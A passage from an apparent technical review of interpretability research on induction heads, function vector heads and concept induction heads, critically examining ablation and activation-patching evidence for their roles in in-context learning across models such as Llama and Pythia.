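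The order of the last two levels is less informative than it looks, because a correct label always has the correct format, so pattern discovery can't come before format compliance. A model that has learned only the format will also guess half the labels right in a balanced two-class task, and a quarter with four classes. The problem is clearest in the true-or-false tasks, where the model started producing "true" or "false" at about 2,000 steps. Its accuracy started to rise at the same time, but guessing in the right format would also have raised it.

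### Whether the heads drive in-context learning

The argument that these heads play a crucial role depends on timing in a single training run. Much else in a language model improves between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, and any of it could produce better few-shot answers. Some relation indexes start to rise at the beginning of training and others later, so some heads will match the timing of either loss reduction or pattern discovery. Ren and colleagues plotted a sample of heads chosen because their index increased, so the plot doesn't show how many heads did not follow the trend. They also dropped the 2.2 threshold for this part of the study, because few heads concentrate their attention that strongly early in training.

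It is also unclear how the heads would help. The answer to "apple, January:" is a digit, whereas a semantic induction head makes a related word that is already in the text more likely. Recognising that an apple is a fruit would be useful, but the word "fruit" is not in the prompt. The heads may contribute indirectly by passing information to later layers, but the relation index does not measure that.

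Ren and colleagues did not ablate these heads, which would be the obvious test. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have ablated or patched heads selected by the relation index either. The closest experiments used heads that researchers chose in other ways. Ren and colleagues list as limitations that they studied only English, only relations between two words or entities, and only models of about 1 billion parameters.

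In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which can continue with "blooming" if the flower is the subject or "made" if the bed is. They forced the four heads to attend only to "bed" at the verb. On a scale from 0 (the model treats the bed as the subject) to 1 (it treats the flower as the subject), the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly favored the true subject.

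Redirecting four random heads instead had a larger effect in 12.3% of Ren and colleagues' resampled comparisons, so the difference was not significant by their 5% criterion. When they measured the effect over all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, which was significant. Heads can therefore track a grammatical relation closely while the model gets most of the same information elsewhere.

Sashida and colleagues found larger effects than Timkey and Linzen when they intervened on many more heads. In GPT-2 XL, they flattened the attention of the 10% of heads that best matched a short grammatical path, such as from "sat" through "chair" to "on". Accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, and by 25.2 points on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model follows a passage. Flattening the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced accuracy less. The effects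 may have been larger than Timkey and Linzen's because disturbing a tenth of all heads leaves fewer others to supply the information.

Both experiments selected heads by attention alone, while Ren and colleagues also require a head to write the related word. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) comes closer to this requirement because it ranks heads by their contribution to the logits when a model retrieves information without repeating it word for word. In Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 such heads cut the score on MuSiQue, a question-answering test, from 0.55 to 0.08, while ablating random heads changed results by at most 0.05. Heads selected by what they write can therefore be essential to a task, but these were selected for retrieval, not for a relation between two words.

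Other work tests the causal role of attention heads in few-shot learning. Crosbie and Shutova (2025) disabled induction heads in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task the model is doing. Neither paper selects heads based on a relation between words.

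Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, come closest to the distinction between format and pattern. They separate heads that push the output towards the set of possible labels from heads that favour the correct label over the others, and report that ablating the two groups has separable effects. In Llama3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for the first role but only the top 50% for the second. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' idea that copying mainly helps with format. It does not show that semantic induction heads find the pattern, because Yang and colleagues identified the second group by its effect on the labels, and those heads might not supply related words.

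## Few-shot tasks after induction heads are removed

If induction heads also match loosely, a model should need them for few-shot prompts, where the new question resembles the earlier examples without repeating them. Crosbie and Shutova tested this on two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They found the heads that do literal induction on random tokens, removed them, and measured how many few-shot questions the models still answered correctly.

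Crosbie and Shutova ranked heads by prefix-matching score alone, because heads with little relevance to induction can also have high copying scores. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the 1,024 heads scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98. They mean-ablated the top 1% and the top 3% of heads, about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B and about 23 and 69 in InternLM2-20B. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

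### Letter patterns and word pairs

The abstract tasks use nonsense labels, so a model can learn their meanings only from the examples. In one letter task, "X H X H" gets the label Foo and four random letters get Bar. In the word task with two labels, a fruit and an animal ("grape shark") get Foo, while a piece of furniture and a profession ("couch soldier") get Bar. A harder version adds a label for a fruit and a profession, and another for a piece of furniture and an animal. This version closely resembles the list Anthropic used for its pattern-matching head, since neither word alone determines the label.

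The table gives accuracy in per cent. The prompt contains 10 examples for tasks with two labels and 20 for tasks with four. An answer counts as correct if the model ranks the right label above the others, so guessing gives 50% with two labels and 25% with four.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
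|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

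The "up to ~32%" loss in Crosbie and Shutova's abstract is the drop from 91.3% to 59.7% in the first row. It is measured in percentage points and comes from the smaller ablation. Removing 3% of the heads caused a drop of 39.8 points on the same task.

The letter tasks are a weak test of loose matching, though, because "X H X H" is a literal repetition. A literal induction head can match the second X to the first, but "Z E W F" has no repeated letter to match. The model could use this difference to tell the two kinds of string apart, so the loss of literal induction might explain much of the drop.

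The word pairs are a better test because, in the two-label version, Crosbie and Shutova excluded examples that shared a word with the question, so "mango monkey" could not appear before "mango shark". Llama-3-8B still lost 30.0 points when the 3% of heads they removed were induction heads, compared with 1.1 when they were random heads. InternLM2-20B lost only 6.5 points on that task but 36.0 with four labels. Either word in a pair is enough to tell two labels apart, but four labels require both. A model that recognised only one of the two categories would get half of the four-label questions right, which is close to the 55.2% that Llama-3-8B scored without its top 1% of induction heads.

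As in Anthropic's list, a literal match on the colon can't determine the right label. The removed heads therefore seem to contribute something that depends on the words' categories. This could be a looser match or another function that the same heads happen to have.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, ran similar tasks on Llama-3.1-8B and scored each label separately. They argued that the items labelled Bar in the original word tasks also follow a consistent pairing, so they replaced them with pairs from several mismatched categories. Removing three or more induction heads lowered accuracy on patterned items by about 76 percentage points in the letter tasks and by 53 to 63 points in the word tasks. Accuracy on unpatterned items showed no clear trend, and in the letter tasks it rose at first. This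 looks partly like a shift towards answering "no pattern", which a single accuracy figure would not show. Removing more heads also produced broken outputs, so some of the damage was general.

### Ordinary language tasks

Crosbie and Shutova also used seven classification tasks in ordinary English. For each task, they measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. On SUBJ, which asks whether a sentence expresses an opinion, the benefit in Llama-3-8B was 22.1 points. Removing 1% of the heads reduced it to 8.0 points, a loss of 63.8%, compared with a loss of 11.8% when random heads were removed.

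Some of the other percentages are weaker evidence that few-shot learning depends on induction heads. On SST-2, a test of sentiment in film reviews, the benefit of the examples fell by 113%, but it was only 2.2 points to begin with. On ETHOS, a hate-speech test, removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B did not reduce the benefit more than removing random heads.

The effect on SST-2 was much larger with nonsense labels. With "Positive" and "Negative" as labels, removing 1% of the heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 94.6% to 92.5%. With "Foo" and "Bar", it fell from 94.0% to 70.7%. The model could evidently still judge sentiment, so it had mostly lost the link between that judgement and an arbitrary label. InternLM2-20B evidently does not rely on its induction heads for the same tasks as Llama-3-8B. Its accuracy barely changed on the "Foo" and "Bar" version of SST-2, going from 94.1% to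 93.4%, but fell from 80.1% to 61.7% on the nonsense-label version of RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another.

### Blocking only the induction pattern

In a second experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would need, by setting those attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. In the word tasks, a token could not attend to any token that had directly followed an earlier token of the same category. For example, a fruit could not attend to the animals that came after earlier fruits. The same rule applied to colons, labels and line breaks, so the final colon could not attend to the earlier labels.

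In Llama-3-8B, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating them. Accuracy on the four-label word pairs was 59.8% with blocking and 55.2% with ablation. With 3% of heads and two labels, accuracy was clearly higher with blocking (82.2%) than with ablation (69.4%). In InternLM2-20B, blocking usually lowered accuracy more than ablation did. Crosbie and Shutova infer from these results that the heads use a "fuzzy" version of prefix matching and copying.

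Crosbie and Shutova also give examples of attention patterns that fit this reading. In Llama-3-8B's highest-scoring head, head 30 of layer 15, the last token of "grape" attends to words that followed other fruits, and the final colon attends mostly to labels, especially the correct one. They acknowledge that the attention to the correct label is not consistent across heads and prompts. Still, the examples are direct evidence that the same head can match both identical tokens and tokens of the same category.

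The blocking experiment is weaker evidence about fuzzy matching than it seems, because it removes literal and fuzzy matches together. All colons are the same token, so stopping the final colon from attending to earlier labels also disables literal induction. In the letter tasks, Crosbie and Shutova blocked attention only for labels, line breaks and colons, and most of the losses were again close to those from ablation. Isolating fuzzy matching would require blocking only the attention between categories.

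Blocking also causes the softmax to redistribute the blocked attention over the remaining positions, so the head may write misleading information into the residual stream, whereas mean-ablation supplies a typical output. This could be why blocking did more harm in InternLM2-20B. Crosbie and Shutova take the extra harm as a sign that the heads depend on the induction pattern, but they report no control that blocks equally many unrelated positions. It is plausible that some induction heads match by category, but the support for this comes more from the word-pair results and the attention examples than from the experiment meant to establish it.

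### Function vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt argue that models' few-shot performance depends mostly on function vector heads, not induction heads. The outputs of these heads are used to form a function vector, which represents the task the examples demonstrate. Adding the vector for "give the antonym" to the residual stream can make the model produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples of them. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced this method.

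Yin and Steinhardt score these heads by activation patching. They first average the output of head $a$ over many prompts for a task $t$, which gives $\bar{a}^t$. Then they shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is. Finally they insert the average into a run on the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ and measure how much the correct answer $y$ gains:

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

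Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. The result is averaged over tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. Yin and Steinhardt measured the effect of ablation on a separate set of 19 tasks.

The score does not depend on where a head attends. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that in the open model GPT-J, the heads with the largest effects attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might. Yet several of these heads show no induction pattern on repeated random tokens. Attention to earlier answers is therefore not enough to identify an induction head in a few-shot prompt.

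Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They gave each head an induction score and a function vector score, and counted the top 2% on each score as heads of that kind. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. The scores were still related, since a head in one group typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

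They then mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads. Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. But ablating the top 10% or 20% of heads by induction score also removes many function vector heads.

So Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment, but spared the top 2% of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still caused a large drop in performance. The two kinds of heads mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

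This shows that the larger models can do these tasks without their other induction heads as long as the best function vector heads are intact. The induction heads may still contribute in the intact model, since other heads may compensate when they are removed. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the function vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers" and "cancellers", and removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points. Removing a group that contains both kinds could therefore understate how much the helpful heads contribute.

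### Function vector heads that began as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as strong function vector heads had high induction scores early on, comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then gradually declined as their function vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

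One explanation is that literal induction is an early, simpler version of the function vector mechanism. This fits the order in which the two appear, but some function vector heads had low induction scores throughout training. Alternatively, heads that start out doing induction may keep doing it and add other functions, which would spread their attention over more positions and lower their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because function vector heads with low induction scores matter so much for accuracy. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

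A test of literal copying on a trained model can miss heads that copied literally earlier in training but now perform a more abstract function.

### Why the two papers disagree

Yin and Steinhardt attribute the difference between their results and earlier work mainly to the choice of metric. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt this measure more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. But Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy, as Yin and Steinhardt did, so the metric cannot explain why those two papers disagree.

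Yin and Steinhardt explain that disagreement by suggesting that some of the removed induction heads may also have been function vector heads. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so the top 2% is about 20 heads, and an overlap of 5% to 15% would be one to three of them. That could be enough to explain the disagreement, since Doan and colleagues saw performance collapse in a similar model after removing three heads. But neither paper measured function vector scores in Llama-3-8B, and the closest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, Llama 2 7B, had unusually low scores.

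The tasks are probably an important part of the answer. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require something the model learned in training, such as a country's capital or the past tense of a verb, so the examples only have to indicate the task, and a function vector can carry that information. A model doesn't learn in training that a fruit and an animal should be called Foo, so it has to get the label from the prompt. Consistent with this, removing induction heads hurt Llama-3-8B's performance on SST-2 far more when the labels were arbitrary. Repeating the ablation with exclusions on the Foo and Bar tasks would test this fairly directly.

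The size of the effect also depends on training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens: a conventional 3-billion-parameter model, one that started shallow and grew by duplicating its layers, and one that applied the same block of layers repeatedly. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the conventional one.

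### A grid walk that literal copying can solve

A model can also appear to have learned an abstract structure when it is only copying. Park and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the sequence of words from a random walk over it, such as "apple bird milk sand". After about 1,000 words, the model gave roughly 90% of its probability to words adjacent to the current one on the grid. When the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors for each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions, the points formed the grid. They concluded that the model had reorganised its representations to reflect the grid, and that this allowed it to predict the next word.

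Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post on an AI research forum and in the ICLR conference's blog track. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so if "bird" followed "apple" earlier, "bird" is a valid step the next time "apple" comes up. Literal induction therefore gives correct answers without any representation of the grid, and a long walk contains most of the possible steps between neighbours for it to copy.

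To test this, Arditi set the outputs of selected heads in the same model to zero:

| Heads removed | Approximate probability on valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |

Spreading probability evenly over the 16 words would give about 0.19, so removing the top 32 induction heads does not eliminate the ability. The model also kept improving as the walk went on without those heads, whereas its improvement levelled off without the top previous-token heads.

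The grid in the plot could be a by-product of the same circuit. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's vector, and in this task the preceding word is always a neighbour. Arditi gave each word a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors. This step alone produced the grid in a two-dimensional plot. In the real model, removing previous-token heads disrupted the grid, while removing induction heads left it in place. However, this explanation doesn't account for why the grid becomes clear only after many words, since previous-token heads work from the start of the text.

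In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome disputes that the grid is only a by-product. He removed a three-dimensional subspace containing most of the grid from the model's internal vectors, and the probability on valid words fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. The model evidently uses something in the subspace Ransome removed, but it need not be a map of the grid. If Arditi is right about how the grid arises, that subspace also holds part of the previous-token record that literal induction uses, so removing it could have damaged ordinary copying.

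Copying whatever came next works on the grid because every earlier successor is a valid answer. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) uses sequences in which the right successor also depends on a hidden context. On these sequences, induction heads relied on what the paper calls "context matching heads". Removing these heads sharply reduced the model's accuracy, and removing even one made it harder for a later induction head to attend to the successor from the right context. The induction heads still copied the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but other heads helped determine which occurrence to use.

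## How concept induction heads were found

Crosbie and Shutova, like Yin and Steinhardt, identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. That test would miss a head that copies only whole words, since random tokens don't form any. In April 2025, Feucht and colleagues published a test for such heads, which they call concept induction heads. They borrowed the idea from a model of human reading in which people can read a word by two routes, sounding it out from its letters or recognising it as a unit. A language model might likewise copy "waxwing" token by token or all at once.

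Both routes produce the same text, so the model's output doesn't show which one it used. The test instead looks at where heads attend just before the model writes "w". A literal induction head attends to the earlier "w", a position that has no information about the "ax" that follows. A head that attends to "wing" then has access to the whole word. If that head's output makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head may be carrying information about all of "waxwing".

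### The two copying scores

The test uses activation patching between two prompts, each with two lines:

| Prompt | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | random tokens, then w, ax, wing | the same random tokens, then w |
| Corrupted | entirely new random tokens | the same second line as in the clean prompt |

In the clean prompt, the second line repeats the first and breaks off after w, so the model can copy the rest of the word. The corrupted prompt gives it nothing to copy. With $x_1 \dots x_n$ for the random tokens, $c_1 \dots c_m$ for the tokens of the word and a bar for the line break, the clean prompt is

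$$x_1 \dots x_n\; c_1 \dots c_m \;|\; x'_1 \dots x'_n\; c'_1$$

Feucht and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt and save one head's output at $x'_n$, the last random token before the final w. They then run the corrupted prompt and substitute the saved output at the same position. Finally, they read off the probability of ax after the final w and subtract its probability in an unpatched run of the corrupted prompt. Averaged over a set $\mathcal{C}$ of words or names, this gives the score for head $h$ in layer $l$:

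$$\text{ConceptCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \Big( P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt, head patched at } x'_n) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt}) \Big)$$

Suppose ax has a probability of 0.0001 in the unpatched run and 0.0012 once the head is patched. Then "waxwing" contributes 0.0011 to the score. These probabilities are invented, but 0.0011 is the actual score of the highest-ranked head in Llama-2-7b, head 1 in layer 14 (14.1 for short).

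Both prompts end in w, so a head that only carried the information "w comes next" would add nothing new. The corrupted first line no longer contains "waxwing", so a literal induction head at the final w can't find an earlier w and copy the ax after it. Any increase in ax therefore has to start from the patched output.

The token copying score uses the same procedure with two changes. Random tokens $r_1 \dots r_m$ take the place of the word, and the score measures the increase in the first of them rather than the second:

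$$\text{TokenCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted prompt, head patched at } x'_n) - P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted prompt}) \Big)$$

Feucht and colleagues also measured the two remaining combinations:

| Copied text | Token measured | Position where the probability is read | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | first, $c_1$ | $x'_n$ | none, since either kind of head could raise it |
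| Name | second, $c_2$ | $c'_1$ | concept copying score |
| Random tokens | first, $r_1$ | $x'_n$ | token copying score |
| Random tokens | second, $r_2$ | $r'_1$ | baseline for the concept copying score |

The set $\mathcal{C}$ consists of 1,024 subjects from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements such as "Paul Chambers plays bass", so the copied text is a name rather than an ordinary word like "waxwing". Feucht and colleagues consider names an adequate substitute because their earlier work on token erasure found that models treat names and ordinary words similarly. But "Chambers" is meaningful by itself, unlike the "ax" in "waxwing", and a head that only recognised surnames could do well on the test.

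Both scores measure how well a head copies, not how it matches. The last random token before the name is the same in both lines of the clean prompt, so a head can find where to attend by an exact match. A high concept copying score is therefore no evidence that the head would also match "dog" to "chien".

### How much a score of 0.0011 can support

An increase of 0.0011 is about a tenth of a percentage point. If the increase were the same for every name, a model that was very unlikely to write ax would still be very unlikely to write it. The effect is also the largest among the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b. Head 14.1 scores about ten times as high as the second-ranked head, which therefore scores roughly 0.0001. *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026), a set of slides for a talk, illustrates the method with even smaller increases of one or two thousandths of a per cent.

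A small change in probability can reflect a larger change in the logit. Going from 0.0001 to 0.0012 multiplies the odds of ax by 12, which adds about 2.5 to its logit. The experiment also patches one head at a time, while every other head still runs on the corrupted prompt. If several heads normally supply the same word, each will look weak alone. Suppose ten heads each double the odds, and their effects on the logit add up. One head would raise the probability of ax from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and all ten together would raise it to about 0.09. Feucht describes the concept heads as seeming to "work together", which is consistent with this explanation, though the single-head scores can't confirm it.

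Averaging over names also obscures whether a head raises the probability of many names or only a few. A mean of 0.0011 over 1,024 names is a total of about 1.1, which could come from a small increase for every name or an increase of 0.28 for just four. In the second case, the head would hardly be a general copier of concepts. Using probabilities instead of logits makes the second case more likely, because the same change in a logit produces a much larger change in probability for a name that already has a moderate probability than for an unlikely one.

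The ranking is good evidence that head 14.1 stands out in Llama-2-7b, and it is a reasonable way to choose a group of candidates for a further experiment. It is weaker evidence about any particular head further down, because the differences in score below second place are all smaller than about 0.0001. Feucht and colleagues later use groups of heads, some with more than 80. Computing the ranking separately on two halves of the names would show how many of those heads were included by chance.

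### Other ways to get a high score

A head might make the second token more likely because it copies whatever token is two places ahead, whether or not the tokens form a word. The random baseline $r_2$ tests this. In all four models, the largest effect any head had on a second random token was at most a third of the largest effect on the second token of a name. Feucht and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the heads copy meaningful units rather than lists of tokens.

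"Preliminary" applies especially to Llama-2-7b, because the comparison is between the strongest heads and that model's strongest concept head is an outlier. An effect of 0.0003 on random tokens would be more than three times smaller than its score of 14.1, but about three times larger than the score of the second-ranked concept head. The names and the random tokens may also have different starting probabilities. A surname is a plausible continuation of a first name, which favours the names, but the random tokens come from shuffled documents and will often be common ones such as a comma, which would favour the baseline. Comparing changes in logits would largely remove this problem.

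The baseline also doesn't rule out a head that detects where a name ends and copies the token there literally. In a two-token name, the second token is also the last, so such a head would raise $c_2$ without representing the name as a whole. On random tokens, it would detect no name and copy nothing, just like a true concept head. Names of three or more tokens avoid this problem because their second token isn't the last. A separate score for these longer names would show how much the problem affects the results.

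A third possibility is that the head passes on only the kind of text to expect. Every item in the test is a name and the corrupted prompt is a jumble, so a head that only signaled "a name comes next" could make "Chambers" more likely after "Paul" without carrying any information about Paul Chambers. Random tokens can't control for this, since no continuation of them is more name-like than another. A better control would patch in the head's output from a prompt with a different name and check whether the original second token still becomes more likely. Feucht and colleagues don't report this control for single heads, but when they patch a large group of concept heads between translation prompts, the model produces the specific word from the other prompt.

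### Where the heads attend

The copying scores depend only on a head's output. Feucht and colleagues also measured attention, because a head that copies a whole word should attend to that word's last token. They tested this in Llama-2-7b with a repeated phrase containing "windowpane", which the tokenizer splits into window, p and ane. At the second "the", just before the word, the top token induction heads attend to window, the next token to copy, while the top concept induction heads attend to ane.

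The last-token matching score turns this example into a measurement. The prompt is the same as before but stops just before the name would be repeated. The score is the average attention that a head at that position pays to the final token of the name:

$$\text{LastTokenMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} A^{(l,h)}[x'_n,\, c_m]$$

The names are split equally among lengths of two, three, four and five tokens. To compute the next-token matching score, Feucht and colleagues again replace the name with random tokens and measure the attention to the first of them, $A^{(l,h)}[x'_n, r_1]$. This is their version of the prefix-matching score.

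In both formulas, $A$ is value-weighted attention, which discounts the attention that idle heads rest on the first token. With $\alpha$ for the raw attention and $v_j$ for the "value vector" that the head would move from position $j$,

$$A[i,j] = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\, \lVert v_j \rVert}{\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, \lVert v_k \rVert}$$

An invented head shows how much difference this can make:

| Attended position | Raw attention | Length of value vector | Value-weighted attention |
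|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| window | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |
| ane | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |

This head gives most of its raw attention to the start of the text, but most of what it passes on comes from "ane". The weighted figure therefore reflects the head's output better than raw attention does, although it ignores the direction of the vectors. Because of the weighting, a head can have a matching score of 0.60 with raw attention of only 15%, so these scores can't be compared with unweighted scores from other papers.

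The top 16 heads of each kind in Llama-2-7b behave largely as expected. Heads that copy the next random token tend to have high next-token matching scores, and heads that promote the second token of a name tend to have high last-token matching scores. The last-token scores are lower overall. Feucht and colleagues suggest that a concept head's attention can spread over a word, since the model may already predict "windowpane" at the token "p" and treat "window" and "p" as a unit.

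Across all heads in Llama-2-7b, the token copying score correlates with next-token matching at $r = 0.63$, and the concept copying score correlates with last-token matching at $r = 0.44$. A linear relation therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in the token scores and 19% in the concept scores. Feucht and colleagues found significant correlations in all four models, but with 1,024 heads, a correlation of about 0.1 is enough for $p < 0.001$. They describe their scatterplots as quite noisy. Because one head scores ten times higher than the next, $r$ may also depend heavily on that head, and a rank correlation would be more robust.

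Attention to the last token therefore does not linearly explain most of the variation in concept copying. An imperfect correlation is expected, because attention shows where a head reads, while the copying score shows the effect of what it reads. A head could attend to "ane" and pass on little useful information. It is harder to explain how a head could raise $c_2$ without attending to the end of the name. Such a head must get its information elsewhere, perhaps from the line break or from a random token to which an earlier head has already copied it.

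The attention results also don't explain how a concept head finds the end of a word. In literal induction, the previous-token head records "the" at "window", but nothing records it at "ane", two tokens later. For a concept head to attend directly to "ane", either earlier layers would have to record there which token came before the whole word, or the head would have to match on something else. Feucht and colleagues identify the heads by their effects and their attention, and do not trace what the QK circuit matches.

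### Where the two kinds of head lie

Feucht and colleagues computed the scores for Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-7b and EleutherAI's Pythia-6.9b. The models are similar in size, but Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, Llama-2 on 2 trillion, OLMo-2 on 4 trillion and Llama-3 on more than 15 trillion. For each model, the researchers plotted the layers of the 16 highest-ranked heads of each kind. Concept induction heads cluster in the early-middle layers, while token induction heads are more scattered and more often in late layers.

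Part of this difference comes from how the scores are defined. The patched head writes its output at $x'_n$, but the concept copying score uses the probability one position later, so the output can affect the score only if an attention head in a later layer moves it there. A head in the last layer therefore has a concept copying score of exactly zero whatever it carries, and heads just below it have few later layers to move their output. This method would make a late head that copied whole words hard to find. The token copying score uses the probability at $x'_n$, which a head in any layer can influence directly.

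There is a good reason for concept heads not to appear in the very first layers, since the model must first combine a word's tokens at its last position. Last-token matching doesn't inherently favor any layer, because it doesn't depend on what happens after the head. Checking which layers contain the heads that rank highest by attention alone would show how much of the clustering is real.

### How far the two kinds overlap

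The main text of *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes the two copying scores as uncorrelated, but its appendix reports that this is true only in Llama-3-8b. The scores are negatively correlated in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Feucht and colleagues take both the lack of correlation and the negative correlation to mean that copying tokens and copying concepts are distinct roles.

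The layer effect would lower the correlation between the two scores, so even a negative correlation would be weak evidence that heads good at one job tend to be bad at the other. If many token heads are in late layers, where the concept copying score can barely rise above zero, the two scores will look unrelated or opposed even if late heads can do both jobs. Comparing heads only with others in the same layer would remove this effect.

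The two lists of highest-ranked heads also overlap little. Each of these models has 1,024 heads, so two unrelated lists of 16 would share a head only about one time in four, while two unrelated lists of 64 would share four heads on average. Feucht and colleagues report a few shared heads in the top 64, which is roughly what we would expect if the two abilities were independent. OLMo-2 and Pythia have more overlap near the top than the Llama models do, so the separation is less clear in those two models.

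Some individual heads also show features of both token and concept induction. In Llama-2-7b, head 11.2 has the third-highest token copying score, but its last-token matching score is relatively high, and in the "windowpane" example it attends to "ane". Head 13.23 ranks high for concepts, yet its next-token matching score is about 0.20. Feucht and colleagues suggest that heads like these may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a whole word. This single rule would produce both outcomes, much like the general algorithm that Olsson and colleagues proposed for heads that both copy and translate. The two outcomes are the same for a one-token word, because its first token is also its last.

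The best-known heads in Llama-2-7b, 14.1 and 11.2, also have other roles. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) lists both among ten function vector heads for the model. The concept copying score can't show whether a head does anything besides copying, because repetition is the only task in its prompts.

Feucht and colleagues used public checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia to follow individual heads through training. Some of OLMo-2's top concept induction heads had high token copying scores early on and became concept heads later. Yin and Steinhardt similarly found that many function vector heads began as induction heads. Concept induction heads might therefore develop out of token induction heads, but the pattern is less clear in Pythia. The published curves also cover only the four highest-ranked heads of each kind, chosen by their final scores, so they can't show how many early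 token heads never changed.

### Reuse of the scores since 2025

The scores have been little used outside the group that introduced them. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested whether the weights of the 80 highest-ranked heads of each kind bring out the meaning and the spelling of words. The two sets of heads differed, which shows that the rankings capture something useful. But the experiment again used only Llama-2-7b and the existing rankings, so it does not test whether the method finds similar heads in other models.

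*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), from the same laboratory, applied the concept copying score to newly trained models. It changed the training to discourage verbatim copying and found that concept heads still developed. This extends the method beyond the original four models, but it is not an independent replication.

Other researchers have mostly used the older tests. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses prefix matching and copying on random tokens to check whether its "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are induction heads. None of the ten heads shows copying on this test. That rules out token induction heads, but a head that copies only whole words could give the same result.

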